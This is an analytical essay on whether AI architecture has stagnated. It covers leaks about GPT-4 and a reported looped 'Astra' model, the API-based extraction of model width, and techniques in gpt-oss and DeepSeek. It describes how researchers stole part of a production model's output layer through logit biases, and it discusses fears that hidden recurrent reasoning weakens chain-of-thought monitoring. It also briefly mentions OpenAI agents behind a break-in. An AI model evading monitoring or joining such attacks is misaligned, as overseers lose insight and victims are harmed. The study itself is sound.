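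The fall was also concentrated in influential journals. The researchers had expected that a switch from publishing to patenting would mainly reduce applied and incremental papers, so this too suggested that companies were not merely reluctant to publish. They concluded that companies had largely withdrawn from research, though they could not definitively rule out a change in publication habits. In an earlier version, *Killing the Golden Goose?* (2015), they linked the withdrawal to globalization and to companies' narrower range of businesses. Some of the drop in the average number of articles per company came from new companies that had never published much, but articles also fell by roughly 20% a decade within a given company.

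Some AI researchers may have moved from architecture to other work, so a missing paper does not necessarily mean that a lab is hiding a discovery.

The comparison is less helpful for measuring how much AI companies are hiding. Arora and colleagues could also track what companies produced through patents, which describe inventions publicly, but an AI company that keeps an architecture as a trade secret leaves no such record. Their evidence from influential journals would also be ambiguous in AI. An embargo on "strategic" papers, such as the one reported at Google DeepMind, holds back the most important work first, so influential papers would become scarcer whether the laboratory was doing less research or concealing more of it.

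## What leaks and outside measurements revealed about closed models

When OpenAI declined to describe GPT-4, outsiders' estimates of its size differed about fifteenfold. Much more specific figures appeared within four months of the launch, apparently from people with inside knowledge. Outsiders have since worked out facts about closed models from the replies, speeds and prices of the companies' services. These measurements are easier to check than leaks, which are hard to verify, but they mostly show a model's size rather than the mechanisms a leak can reveal.

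### GPT-4 as a mixture of experts

In June 2023 the programmer George Hotz, who did not work at OpenAI, said on the Latent Space podcast that GPT-4 was a mixture of eight models with 220 billion parameters each. In July SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, published a longer account. It described a network of 120 layers and 16 experts, each with about 111 billion parameters. A router sent each token to two experts, and every token also used about 55 billion shared parameters.

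The two accounts give similar parameter totals but describe different designs. Hotz's eight experts of 220 billion parameters each add up to 1.76 trillion, while SemiAnalysis's sixteen experts of 111 billion each, plus 55 billion shared parameters, add up to 1.83 trillion. In the SemiAnalysis version each token uses about 277 billion parameters, but two experts of the size Hotz gave would use 440 billion, requiring about 60% more computation per token. The similar totals would be good evidence if the accounts came from independent sources, but not if both are versions of one report that someone garbled while passing it on.

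Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided the best-known corroboration in March 2024. He showed performance figures for a model labelled "GPT-MoE-1.8T" (MoE stands for mixture of experts) and said that OpenAI's most advanced model had about 1.8 trillion parameters. Nvidia makes the chips that OpenAI uses, so he was in a position to know, but the figure had been circulating for eight months and he may have just repeated it. OpenAI did not confirm it. By the end of that year, *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) gave 1.8 trillion as GPT-4's size without citing a source, as many analysts now do. A wrong figure could have become standard in the same way, because a company that keeps its designs secret has little reason to correct mistakes about them.

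If the reports were right, GPT-4 used an idea that was already public. Google researchers had been publishing transformers with mixtures of experts since 2020, and in January 2021 they described one with 1.6 trillion parameters, 19 months before OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. Outsiders learned that a frontier laboratory had made the method work in its best model. That would not have added to a count of new architectural ideas, but it would have been valuable to rivals deciding whether to risk an expensive training run on the same method.

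The leaked details were also the easiest to pass on. A parameter count fits in a headline, and someone who knows little about the project can remember it. OpenAI's engineers may also have found a better way to train the router or keep such a large run stable. Such an improvement takes pages to explain and would interest few readers, so its absence from the leaks is weak evidence that it did not exist.

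### How recurrent depth works

The technology publication The Information reported on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, uses a technique called recurrent depth. The article, *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, appeared two days before the model's launch.

An ordinary transformer sends each token's vector through its stack of layers once. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, sends the vector through some or all of its layers more than once before it produces the next token. If a block of k layers runs L times, the vector goes through k × L layers of computation, but the model stores parameters for only k layers. Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model whose 22 layers run twice, so each token gets 44 layers of processing.

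The loop can be limited to some of the network's layers. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a four-layer model that runs its two middle layers three times. The vector passes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so it takes eight steps using the parameters of four layers.

Looping saves memory but not computation. By the rule that fitted GPT-3, a layer with vectors of length d holds about 12d² parameters, so fifty layers with vectors of length 8,000 hold about 38 billion. If the stack runs twice, each token needs as much computation as in a model of 77 billion parameters, but the chips store only 38 billion. Kahn (2026) writes in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that the method reduces the computing power needed for each prompt. Adding a second pass to an existing model would reduce it only if the model then answered in fewer than half as many tokens.

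Repeating a layer also adds no capacity to store knowledge, because it applies the same parameters to a changed vector. Astral Codex Ten compares looping to giving a mathematician more time with a problem, and adding new layers to finding a mathematician with more training. New layers should usually help more, but they take up more memory.

### The published forerunners

In 2018, Google researchers proposed the Universal Transformer, an early looped design in which the number of passes could vary from token to token. They reported better results than an ordinary transformer on several algorithmic tasks and on translation. However, it did so badly in tests by Narang and colleagues three years later that other developers had good reason to drop it.

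Later work made looping look more promising for reasoning. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), Saunshi and colleagues at Google tested looped models on synthetic problems such as adding several numbers. A model with k layers run L times nearly matched an ordinary model with k × L layers, and did much better than a model with k layers run once. Looped models were worse at predicting ordinary text than models that used the same amount of computation in separate layers, but they fell less far behind on reasoning tests than this would suggest. One would expect this if looping gives a model more steps to work with but no more space for facts.

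Geiping, McLeish and colleagues built a larger version, with 3.5 billion parameters, in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). Two layers read the text, four form the loop, and two produce the output. Each pass receives the result of the previous pass and the output of the first two layers, so the model keeps access to what it read. They varied the number of passes during training so that users could choose the number later. With 32 passes, a token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers of computation, although the model has only eight.

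More passes improved the model's answers to reasoning questions, up to the amount of computation used by a 50-billion-parameter model. On most tests, the model was roughly as good as an early 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), a Chinese news report on Astra, wrongly reported that the small model had matched the results of a 50-billion-parameter one. Readers who believed both this claim and the Astra story would have expected far more from the technique than its inventors had shown.

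It is also unclear how many passes are worth the extra computation. According to Raschka, Nanbeige's developers settled on two because further passes gained very little and made training much slower. A developer with more computing power might choose a different number, but using many passes has not proved practical in a leading commercial model.

### What OpenAI has confirmed about Astra

The technical claims in The Information's story came from one unnamed person with knowledge of Astra's development, according to flyingpenguin's *OpenAI Astra “Secret Technique” Actually a Decade Old*, a blog post that harshly criticizes the story. The person said that OpenAI used recurrence in both training and running the model, and limited the recurrence so that people could still follow the model's written reasoning. The story cited no document, benchmark or description of the architecture.

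Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the reporting was "confused". *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes him as writing that the computation graph of the company's present frontier models, including Astra, has a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here means the number of steps that have to happen one after another. If GPT-4 had the 120 layers that SemiAnalysis described, Astra could apply at most about 240 layers to a token. Pachocki did not say how the layers are arranged, and his statement is consistent with 120 layers that run twice, 60 that run four times, or 200 that run once.

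Pachocki's limit may not apply to a whole answer either. While a model works on one token, it stores keys and values that its attention layers use for later tokens. In an ordinary transformer, each layer reads only the keys and values it stored for earlier tokens, so a late layer's result can reach an early layer only after the model has written a token. Geiping and colleagues describe a memory-saving arrangement that lets early passes on a new token use the results of late passes on previous tokens. A chain of computation can then grow longer from token to token without appearing in the text. This would be consistent with Pachocki's statement if he meant depth per token, but no public evidence shows that Astra works this way.

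News outlets described OpenAI's position differently. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that OpenAI disputes the story. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* noted that Pachocki had not denied the use of recurrent depth. Kahn wrote that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited how much the model uses the looped design, which would confirm that it uses one. After the launch, South Korean broadcaster SBS's *"인간이 읽을 수 없는 지능이 나타났다"…선 넘기 시작한 GPT-6?* reported that OpenAI had not clearly said that Astra is a looped transformer. According to Kahn, Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later.

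OpenAI has been more open about the model's behavior. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem, is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It does not mention recurrent depth. Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline to more intelligent models rather than changes in architecture, according to Gizmodo. Looping could have the same effect, because a model that does more computation before each token may need to write fewer intermediate steps. But as Raschka points out, a larger model without loops may also need fewer. The decline is therefore only weak evidence for the story.

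| Claim about Astra | Who makes it | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| It uses recurrent depth | One unnamed person, via The Information | No clear confirmation or denial |
| OpenAI limited the looping to keep reasoning legible | The same person; Kahn also attributes it to OpenAI staff | No official description |
| Its depth is at most about twice GPT-4's | Pachocki | On the record, without layer counts |
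| Its chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's | OpenAI | On the record, with test results |
| Looping made it harder to monitor | Some outside critics | Korbak gives a different cause |

### Whether Astra would count as a new architecture

A loop changes how the layers of a network connect, so it is a change to the architecture even if every layer inside it is conventional. It departs further from the 2017 design than most of the changes Raschka found in open models, such as a new activation function. He calls it "just a tiny architectural tweak", and the code for a basic loop is short. But code length is a poor measure of importance, since a small change can alter how many steps a model takes before it writes anything.

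The idea of recurrent depth was eight years old by the time of the story. According to the blog flyingpenguin, The Information wrote that no major commercially available language model had used it before. The blog objects that Nanbeige had released its looped model five weeks earlier, but a free model with 3 billion parameters is hardly a major commercial product. The blog also says that Pachocki rejected the claim of novelty, but the words it quotes from him don't show that, and his post was about depth and monitoring.

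If the story is correct, frontier laboratories have moved further from the original transformer than outsiders could see, but they have not necessarily discovered a new principle. The more valuable secret might be how OpenAI made an unpromising public idea work in a very large model, including which layers it loops, how often, and how it keeps training stable. The public accounts include none of these details. Counting new mechanisms would therefore miss any efficiency gain in Astra, which might be substantial.

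The two leaks also came at different distances from the work they described:

| | GPT-4 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Idea published for transformers | 2020 | 2018 |
| Earliest dated sign of use | Training finished in August 2022 | Possibly by July 2026 |
| Launch | 14 March 2023 | 3 September 2026 |
| Leak | June and July 2023 | 1 September 2026 |
| Full description from OpenAI | None | None |

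Outsiders learned of GPT-4's mixture of experts 10 or 11 months after OpenAI finished training the model. The lag for Astra is uncertain because OpenAI has not said whether or when it adopted looped layers. The unnamed person said that a related model powered the agents behind a break-in in July. If that model also looped its layers, the lag was more than a month. SBS reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted in April about starting to train GPT-6. If he meant this literally and the design was already settled, the lag was closer to five months. OpenAI itself has not described either model's design, so the publication lag continues for both.

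The Astra story attracted attention because the reported change could affect safety. In a joint statement in July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had warned that models might stop putting their reasoning into words. The statement cited the paper by Geiping and colleagues, flyingpenguin notes. After the Astra story appeared, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had used chains of thought to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents, wrote that this might be the worst development for AI safety so far, according to Gizmodo. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked about "opaque recurrence" in Astra. The safety concern gave a person inside the company a reason to talk about the change and reporters a reason to publish it. People would have much less reason to leak or report a new attention layer that halved training costs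 without affecting oversight.

The two cases do not establish that frontier laboratories mostly adopt ideas from the public literature, because leaks would tend to concern published ideas even if laboratories had many unpublished ones. Reporters can check and explain a technique more easily when it already has a name and a set of papers. An unnamed mechanism that only a few engineers understand is less likely to reach them in a form they can use. Two cases are far too few to correct for this bias.

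### Measuring width from output scores

Outsiders can determine a closed model's width, the length d of the vector that represents each token, without help from insiders. The output layer multiplies the final vector h by a matrix W, which has one row for each vocabulary entry, to produce Wh, the list of scores that the model converts into probabilities. The vocabulary may have 100,000 entries, while h has only a few thousand numbers. Every list of scores is a combination of the same d columns of W, so the lists all lie in a space with at most d dimensions.

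In a toy model with a vocabulary of three tokens and a width of two, each list of scores is a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points lie on one plane. Anyone who collects enough of them can see that they span only two dimensions, which is the model's width. For a real model, an outsider collects more lists than the width could plausibly be, puts them in a matrix and counts the independent directions. Rounding errors make the count slightly inexact, but the singular values, which measure how much each direction contributes, fall sharply after the d-th.

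Companies did not offer complete lists of scores. OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only a handful of the most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to any token's score. Researchers could add a large bias to an unlikely token so that the interface would return its probability. They then subtracted the bias and compared the result with a reference token to recover the original score relative to the reference. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave them a complete list for one prompt.

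Carlini and colleagues used this approach in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, published in March 2024. For less than 20 dollars, they extracted the whole output matrix of each of two older OpenAI models, up to a change of coordinates, and found widths of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also measured the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, then a widely used model behind ChatGPT, but agreed not to publish the figure. This evidence is much firmer than a leak because OpenAI had approved the extraction and helped confirm that it worked.

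Within days Finlayson and colleagues published *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, which estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's width at about 4,096 and inferred that it probably had around 7 billion parameters if it was an ordinary transformer. The 12d² rule gives about 200 million parameters per layer at that width, or 6.4 billion for 32 layers, a common number for open models of that width. But Mixtral, an open mixture of experts with the same width, has about 47 billion parameters, nearly seven times the estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo, so even a precise measurement of width left the model's size uncertain.

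The method also cannot detect a loop, because it uses only the scores from the last layer. A stack of layers can have the same width whether it runs once or four times. Finlayson and colleagues showed that the space of possible scores works as a signature, which changes when a provider changes the output layer. Customers could use it to notice that a company had replaced a model without telling them, but not to learn how the new one differed.

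OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to the attack. OpenAI stopped letting customers use biases to alter the probabilities it reported, which made the attack far more expensive. The published widths belong to models that were already old or cheap, and were measured before the companies restricted their interfaces. The most advanced models are the hardest to learn about this way, as they are from published documents.

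### Estimating size from price and speed

Price and speed are harder to hide. To produce a token, chips must read the model's parameters from memory, so a bigger model is slower on the same hardware. If the parameters occupy 200 gigabytes and the chips together can read 20 terabytes a second, they can read all the parameters 100 times a second, which limits each user to about 100 tokens a second. For a model eight times as large, the limit would be about 12.5. Serving many users with each reading lowers the cost per token but does not raise this limit.

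Erdil, then at Epoch AI, applied this reasoning to OpenAI's models in December 2024. GPT-4o produced 100 to 150 tokens a second and cost $10 per million tokens of output. GPT-4 Turbo produced at most about 55 tokens a second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil modeled the cost of running GPT-4 and smaller versions of it on rented Nvidia H200 chips, and concluded that GPT-4o was probably about an eighth the size of GPT-4, with around 200 billion parameters. He said this figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two. He guessed that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was slower and cost $15, had around 400 billion.

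Both estimates depend partly on the leak. Erdil scaled down from a GPT-4 with 1.8 trillion parameters, so any error in that number carries over to his GPT-4o estimate. He also had to assume how much OpenAI charges above its costs. A model looks smaller than it is if the company cuts prices to win customers, and larger if weak competition lets the company charge more. Comparing models from the same company is more reliable than either absolute figure, since the company's habits are likely to affect both models similarly.

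Frontier models seem to have become about ten times smaller while their abilities improved, which matters for the stagnation claim. Erdil's explanations have little to do with architecture. Developers trained smaller models on more text because heavy use had made large ones expensive to run, and they taught small models to imitate larger ones. The 2022 correction to the balance between model size and amount of training text also favored smaller models. These explanations are plausible, but we can't use prices and speeds to distinguish them from architectural changes that also make a model cheaper to run, such as sharing keys and values among attention heads.

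Erdil gave an 80% probability that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4. Outsiders would still struggle to check this forecast, because the companies have not published parameter counts and his method, which estimates size from speed, would be unreliable for models with recurrent depth. Such models run the same layers several times, and chips normally have to read those layers again on every pass. A model with 25 layers that run four times would therefore be about as slow as one with 100 separate layers of the same width. Anyone who estimated its size from its speed would credit it with nearly four times as many parameters as it has, and would see no sign that its layers were looped.

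## What open-weight models and technical reports revealed

Outsiders can inspect an open-weight model directly, so they don't have to estimate its size from its speed or guess whether its layers run more than once. Open-weight releases provide two kinds of evidence about whether architecture has stagnated. If a company that normally keeps its designs secret releases a model, outsiders can check it for mechanisms that nobody had published. And because some companies, such as DeepSeek, routinely publish their designs, outsiders can also see how many useful ideas a laboratory near the frontier finds.

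### The parts of gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Between those releases, it trained GPT-4 and several reasoning models without describing their architectures. If its researchers had developed many secret architectural ideas in that time, some might have appeared in the new models.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the larger model as a mixture of experts with 36 layers. Each layer has 128 experts, and a router sends each token through the four with the highest scores. Each expert has three 2,880 by 2,880 matrices, or about 24.9 million parameters. The experts in all 36 layers therefore hold about 114.7 billion parameters, which matches OpenAI's figure, and the rest of the model holds about 2 billion. Each token uses about 5.1 billion parameters. Google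 researchers had described mixtures of experts for an older type of network in 2017 and for transformers in 2020.

The attention layers in gpt-oss alternate between letting a token draw on the whole text and limiting it to a window of 128 tokens. OpenAI researchers had published this kind of pattern in 2019, and Brown and colleagues reported in 2020 that GPT-3 used it. Raschka writes in *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss* that he learned of GPT-3's windowed layers from the gpt-oss announcement and went back to the 2020 paper to check. Even a specialist outside a company can therefore overlook a published detail of its models for five years.

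Within each layer of gpt-oss, 64 heads compute their own queries but share eight sets of keys and values. Noam Shazeer of Google proposed a single shared set in 2019, and Ainslie and colleagues, also at Google, proposed several sets in 2023 under the name grouped-query attention. Sharing shrinks the cache, where the model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. Each key or value has 64 numbers, so with separate keys and values for all 64 heads, a layer would store 2 × 64 × 64 = 8,192 numbers per token. With eight sets, it stores 1,024. The windowed layers also need to keep only the last 128 tokens. At two bytes per number, sharing and windows together shrink the cache from 77 gigabytes to about 5 for the longest text the model accepts, about 131,000 tokens.

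gpt-oss marks the order of tokens with rotary position embeddings, which Su and colleagues introduced in *RoFormer* in 2021. The model rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. The dot product of a query at position 10 and a key at position 7 then depends on the difference between their angles, which is the same wherever a query comes three tokens after a key.

The learned attention sink is the newest of the main parts. In ordinary attention, the weights on the tokens must add up to one, so a head has to spread its weight over the tokens even when none are relevant. OpenAI gave each head one extra learned number, b. The weight of token j becomes exp(sⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(sᵢ)), where s is the usual score and the sum runs over all tokens in range. If three tokens each score −4, ordinary attention gives each a weight of one third. With b at 0, each gets about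 0.017, and the head adds almost nothing to the current token's vector.

OpenAI cites public sources for this part too, both from 2023. The programmer Evan Miller had proposed in a blog post that one be added to the denominator, and Xiao and colleagues had studied how attention sinks keep models stable on very long texts. OpenAI's version replaces Miller's constant with a number that each head learns.

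| Part | GPT-2 (2019) | gpt-oss-120b (2025) | Replacement public since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block | One per layer | 128 experts, four per token | 2017; in transformers, 2020 |
| Activation function | GELU | A variant of SwiGLU | 2020 |
| Range of attention | Whole text in every layer | Whole text or 128 tokens, alternating | 2019 |
| Keys and values | A separate set for each head | Eight sets for 64 heads | 2019 (one set), 2023 (groups) |
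| Position | A learned vector for each position | Rotation of queries and keys | 2021 |
| Attention sink | None | One learned number per head | 2023 |
| Normalization | LayerNorm | RMS norm | 2019 |

A few details of OpenAI's gpt-oss models have no obvious precedent. OpenAI calls its SwiGLU "unconventional" because it limits extreme values and adds a shortcut around part of the calculation. Raschka noticed bias terms in the attention layers that he had not seen since GPT-2 and that most engineers consider redundant. He also found the 128-token window remarkably small. These are new settings and small adjustments rather than new mechanisms, and he saw "nothing novel or unusual at first glance" in the overall design. The newsletter Interconnects similarly wrote in *gpt-oss* that the models follow the trends of other leading open models.

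The model Raschka found most similar to gpt-oss was Qwen3, which Alibaba had released three months earlier. A Qwen3 model of similar size to gpt-oss-20b has 48 layers rather than 24, but its token vectors are shorter, with 2,048 numbers rather than 2,880. It divides its feed-forward layers into 128 small experts and uses eight per token, while gpt-oss-20b has 32 larger ones and uses four. Apart from these dimensions, the main difference is that Qwen3 has no windowed layers. OpenAI, which normally keeps its models closed, had arrived at nearly the same network as a company in another country. Raschka guesses that such similarities arise because staff move between laboratories and because nobody has found anything better than the transformer.

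The release also gives an unusually clear example of capability changing while architecture stays the same. Users can set gpt-oss to low, medium or high reasoning effort, which changes how much the model writes before it answers but not its weights. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, the larger model's accuracy without tools rose from 50.4% at low effort to 92.5% at high effort. GPT-2 could not do anything comparable, and the parts in the table explain little of that difference, which comes mostly from size, data and reinforcement learning.

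### Whether OpenAI held its best ideas back

Nearly every architectural component of gpt-oss had already been published, which counts against the existence of a large stock of unpublished architectural ideas. But a company can leave its best methods out of a model it releases. In *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had used its "most advanced pre-training and post-training techniques". That claim covers training, not network design, and outsiders cannot check it because OpenAI did not release the training code or data.

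OpenAI also had practical reasons to choose a conventional design. It wanted the larger model to run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller one on consumer hardware. It had also arranged for many outside software projects and cloud companies to support the models at launch, which is easier when the parts are standard. An idea that helps only models with trillions of parameters would have been useless in these models, even if it was valuable in GPT-5, which OpenAI launched the same week.

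How much an outsider should infer from the release depends on how likely OpenAI was to publish a conventional design with or without a better architecture. If the probability was 95% without one and 70% with one, someone who began with even odds should put the chance that OpenAI had nothing better at about 58%. If OpenAI would certainly have kept a better architecture out of the release, the release is no evidence that it lacked one. The release would be much stronger evidence if there were some reason to think that OpenAI wanted to show its best work.

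OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b performs nearly as well as o4-mini, one of its closed reasoning models at the time, on core reasoning tests. Whatever OpenAI's motives, that level of performance therefore does not require a secret architecture. OpenAI reached it by combining known parts with its own data and training methods, about which the model card discloses much less. The card names the main subjects of the training text and reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. But it gives the size of that text only as "trillions of tokens", and it compares the reinforcement learning to that used for OpenAI's o3 without describing the algorithm. The result is consistent with the view that laboratories moved their effort from architecture to data and training, though OpenAI may also have used a stronger closed model to teach the open one.

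### Weights from xAI, Google and Meta

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has released models that it built for its own products, so the suspicion that a company designed a tame model for the public applies less to them. In March 2024 it published the weights of Grok-1, which has 314 billion parameters and eight experts per layer, two of which process each token. In August 2025 it published Grok 2.5, which Musk called the company's best model of the previous year. Raschka's wider comparison of open models describes Grok 2.5 as another design with eight large experts, an older style that most developers were leaving for many small ones. A real flagship of 2024 was thus somewhat behind the published state of the art in this respect. The weights cannot show what xAI has changed since.

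Google keeps the design of Gemini mostly secret but releases smaller models called Gemma. According to Raschka, Gemma 2 alternated full and windowed attention layers, with a window of 4,096 tokens. Gemma 3 had five windowed layers for every full one and a window of 1,024 tokens. On a long text, only one layer in six has to store data for every token, compared with one in two in Gemma 2, so the cache is about a third as large. In Google's own comparisons, the windows had minimal effect on model quality. Google thus disclosed real progress in making models cheaper to run, which it achieved by extending a known technique.

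Meta's flagship Muse Spark 1.2 uses about 5% of its parameters for each token, compared with 4.4% for gpt-oss-120b and 5.5% for DeepSeek-V3. These similar fractions suggest that laboratories are converging on how sparse to make a large model, but they don't show whether Meta's router or attention layers work in the usual way.

### How DeepSeek compressed the attention cache

DeepSeek publishes its model weights and long technical reports, so outsiders can see what one capable laboratory has found rather than what it chose to put in a side project. Its best-known architectural change is multi-head latent attention, introduced in DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024. Grouped-query attention shrinks the key-value cache by using fewer keys and values, whereas multi-head latent attention keeps a separate key and value for every head and stores them all in compressed form.

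The layer multiplies a token's vector by a matrix to produce a much shorter vector c, and caches c. Two more matrices can expand c into the keys and values of all the heads, but in practice the model does not need to compute the keys. If W is the matrix that turns c into a key, the score qᵀ(Wc) equals (Wᵀq)ᵀc, so the model can apply Wᵀ to the new token's query once and compare the result directly with the compressed vectors of all earlier tokens. A similar rearrangement avoids computing the values.

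Rotary positions prevent this shortcut, as Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025) explain in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*. The rotation sits between the query and W and changes with the distance between the two tokens, so no single matrix can absorb it. DeepSeek therefore left position out of the compressed keys and added a short extra key, shared by all heads, that carries only position. The model adds the score from the compressed part to the score from the positional part.

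In each layer, DeepSeek-V3 caches 576 numbers per token, 512 for the compressed vector and 64 for the positional key. Ordinary attention with the same 128 heads, each with a key and a value of 128 numbers, would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers, about 57 times as many. Over 61 layers, at two bytes per number, the cache falls from about 4 megabytes per token to 70 kilobytes.

Few developers would build a model of that size with ordinary attention, so grouped-query attention is a more useful comparison. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from DeepSeek, reports a cache of 328 kilobytes per token for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the cache takes 66.1 gigabytes in the Llama model and 8.8 in DeepSeek-V2, according to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026). With the smaller cache, a company can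 serve several times as many long conversations on the same chips.

OpenAI's gpt-oss achieves a similar saving with two older and simpler ideas. On a long text, its full-attention layers store 1,024 numbers per token and its windowed layers almost nothing, an average of about 512 per layer, slightly less than DeepSeek's 576. The methods are not equivalent, since half the layers in gpt-oss cannot attend to text beyond the window, while every layer of DeepSeek-V3 can. But judged by its effect on memory use rather than its novelty, latent attention is not a larger advance than the design of gpt-oss.

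The improvements DeepSeek reported for V2 also came from several changes. The company reported that V2 needed 93.3% less cache than its earlier 67-billion-parameter model, cost 42.5% less to train and generated text up to 5.76 times as fast. The older model used grouped-query attention in 95 layers and stored about 389 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number. At the same precision, V2's 60 layers would store about 69 kilobytes, a reduction of 82%. The rest of the reduction came from storing each number in about six bits instead of sixteen, which does not depend on the architecture. The saving in training cost probably came mostly from the mixture of experts, since V2 uses 21 billion parameters per token and the older model used all 67 billion.

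DeepSeek tested latent attention by training pairs of mixture-of-experts models that differed mainly in the type of attention. It reported that the latent models scored better than those with ordinary attention, and that the larger latent model needed only 4% as much cache as its counterpart. This surprised Wang and Kantarcioglu, because compression can only discard information. They suspect that the separate positional key caused the improvement. DeepSeek did not publish a test of that key on its own, so the reason for the improvement remains unknown even though the design, code and weights are public.

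Latent attention mainly makes models cheaper to run. When a model generates text, its chips spend much of their time reading the cache from memory, and compressing the cache leaves less to read. It also requires more arithmetic, because each head now compares vectors of 576 numbers instead of 128, but this is usually a good trade on current chips. An experiment that measured only how much training compute a model needs to reach a given loss would show little of this benefit.

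### Experts, load balancing and multi-token prediction

DeepSeek changed the feed-forward layers to make training more efficient. It split each expert into several smaller ones and had the router select proportionally more of them, so computation stayed the same. A layer that selects two of 16 experts can combine them in 120 ways. If each expert is split into four, the router selects eight of 64, which allows about 4.4 billion combinations. DeepSeek also sent every token through one or more shared experts, so that the others would not each have to learn common knowledge.

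DeepSeek first described these changes in *DeepSeekMoE* in January 2024, with controlled tests on small models. A model with 2 billion parameters performed about as well as a conventional mixture of experts with 1.5 times the expert parameters and computation. By V3, each token used eight chosen experts and one shared expert. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek calculate that V3 takes about 250 billion operations per training token, against 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. The two companies also trained on different data, so this tenfold difference does not measure the effect of architecture alone.

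A router can end up sending most tokens to the same few experts, which leaves the others poorly trained and some chips idle. The usual remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss. The penalty multiplies each expert's share of tokens by its average routing score, then sums the results. Wang and Kantarcioglu point out that if the average scores are equal, the penalty has the same value however unevenly the tokens are distributed. The penalty can also make the model worse, because it pulls training away from predicting text.

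V3 largely replaces the penalty with an adjustable bias for each expert. The router adds the bias to an expert's score when selecting experts, but not when weighting their outputs. After each training step, the bias falls slightly for an overloaded expert and rises slightly for an underused one. If one expert scores 0.30 and another 0.28, a bias of −0.03 on the first sends the token to the second. DeepSeek compared the two methods at two model sizes and reported better results for the bias on most tests. V3 keeps a small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

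Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta published a version of multi-token prediction in 2024, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge inspired the one in DeepSeek's V3. During training, a small additional module predicts the token after next, so the model gets more feedback from the same text. During generation, the module can propose a second token for the main network to check. DeepSeek reported that 85% to 90% of these proposals were right, which made generation about 1.8 times as fast. It also reported that models trained with the module scored higher than those trained without it. Wang and Kantarcioglu object that this comparison did not count the additional training time, so V3's report establishes a gain in quality for a given amount of text but not for a given amount of computing.

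The reports also describe engineering methods, some of which outsiders have improved. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, lets chips compute while they exchange data, but it has to keep two copies of the model's parameters. After DeepSeek published the method, other researchers showed that its two-way schedule was unnecessary. A closed laboratory might have kept using the more complicated version, so this is a small example of publication speeding up research.

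### Sparse and linear attention

None of these changes removed the most computationally demanding feature of attention, which is that a full-attention layer compares each token with every earlier one. Doubling the length of a text therefore roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Zhao and colleagues called this a "formidable challenge" in May 2025 and named sparse attention and linear-time designs as possible solutions. Chinese laboratories released models of both kinds within months.

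DeepSeek chose sparse attention, releasing an experimental version in September 2025. A recent revision of *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) dates the full DeepSeek-V3.2 to December. A small component called an indexer quickly scores all earlier tokens, and the main attention layer then processes only the 2,048 with the highest scores. For a text of 128,000 tokens, this reduces the main layer's comparisons from about 8.2 billion per head to about 260 million. The indexer still scores every pair, so total computation continues to grow with the square of the length, but each of its comparisons requires much less computation.

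The gain is in inference on long texts, and DeepSeek did not claim that the model became better. It converted an existing model, gave the old and new versions matching later training, and reported similar scores on most tests. The conversion required further training on hundreds of billions of tokens, so the new version had seen more text. The comparison is still better than most because both versions started from the same weights.

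Linear attention eliminates the growing cache. If a layer weights each value by the plain dot product q·k instead of its exponential, the output for a query is (Σ vⱼkⱼᵀ)q. The sum in brackets is a matrix of fixed size, which the layer can update with each new token before discarding that token's key and value. With keys and values of 128 numbers, the matrix has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries, as many as an ordinary head stores for 64 tokens. Beyond 64 tokens, linear attention uses less memory. But in a long text, thousands of tokens share the same matrix and can overwrite one another's information, so the layer is worse at retrieving one exact detail.

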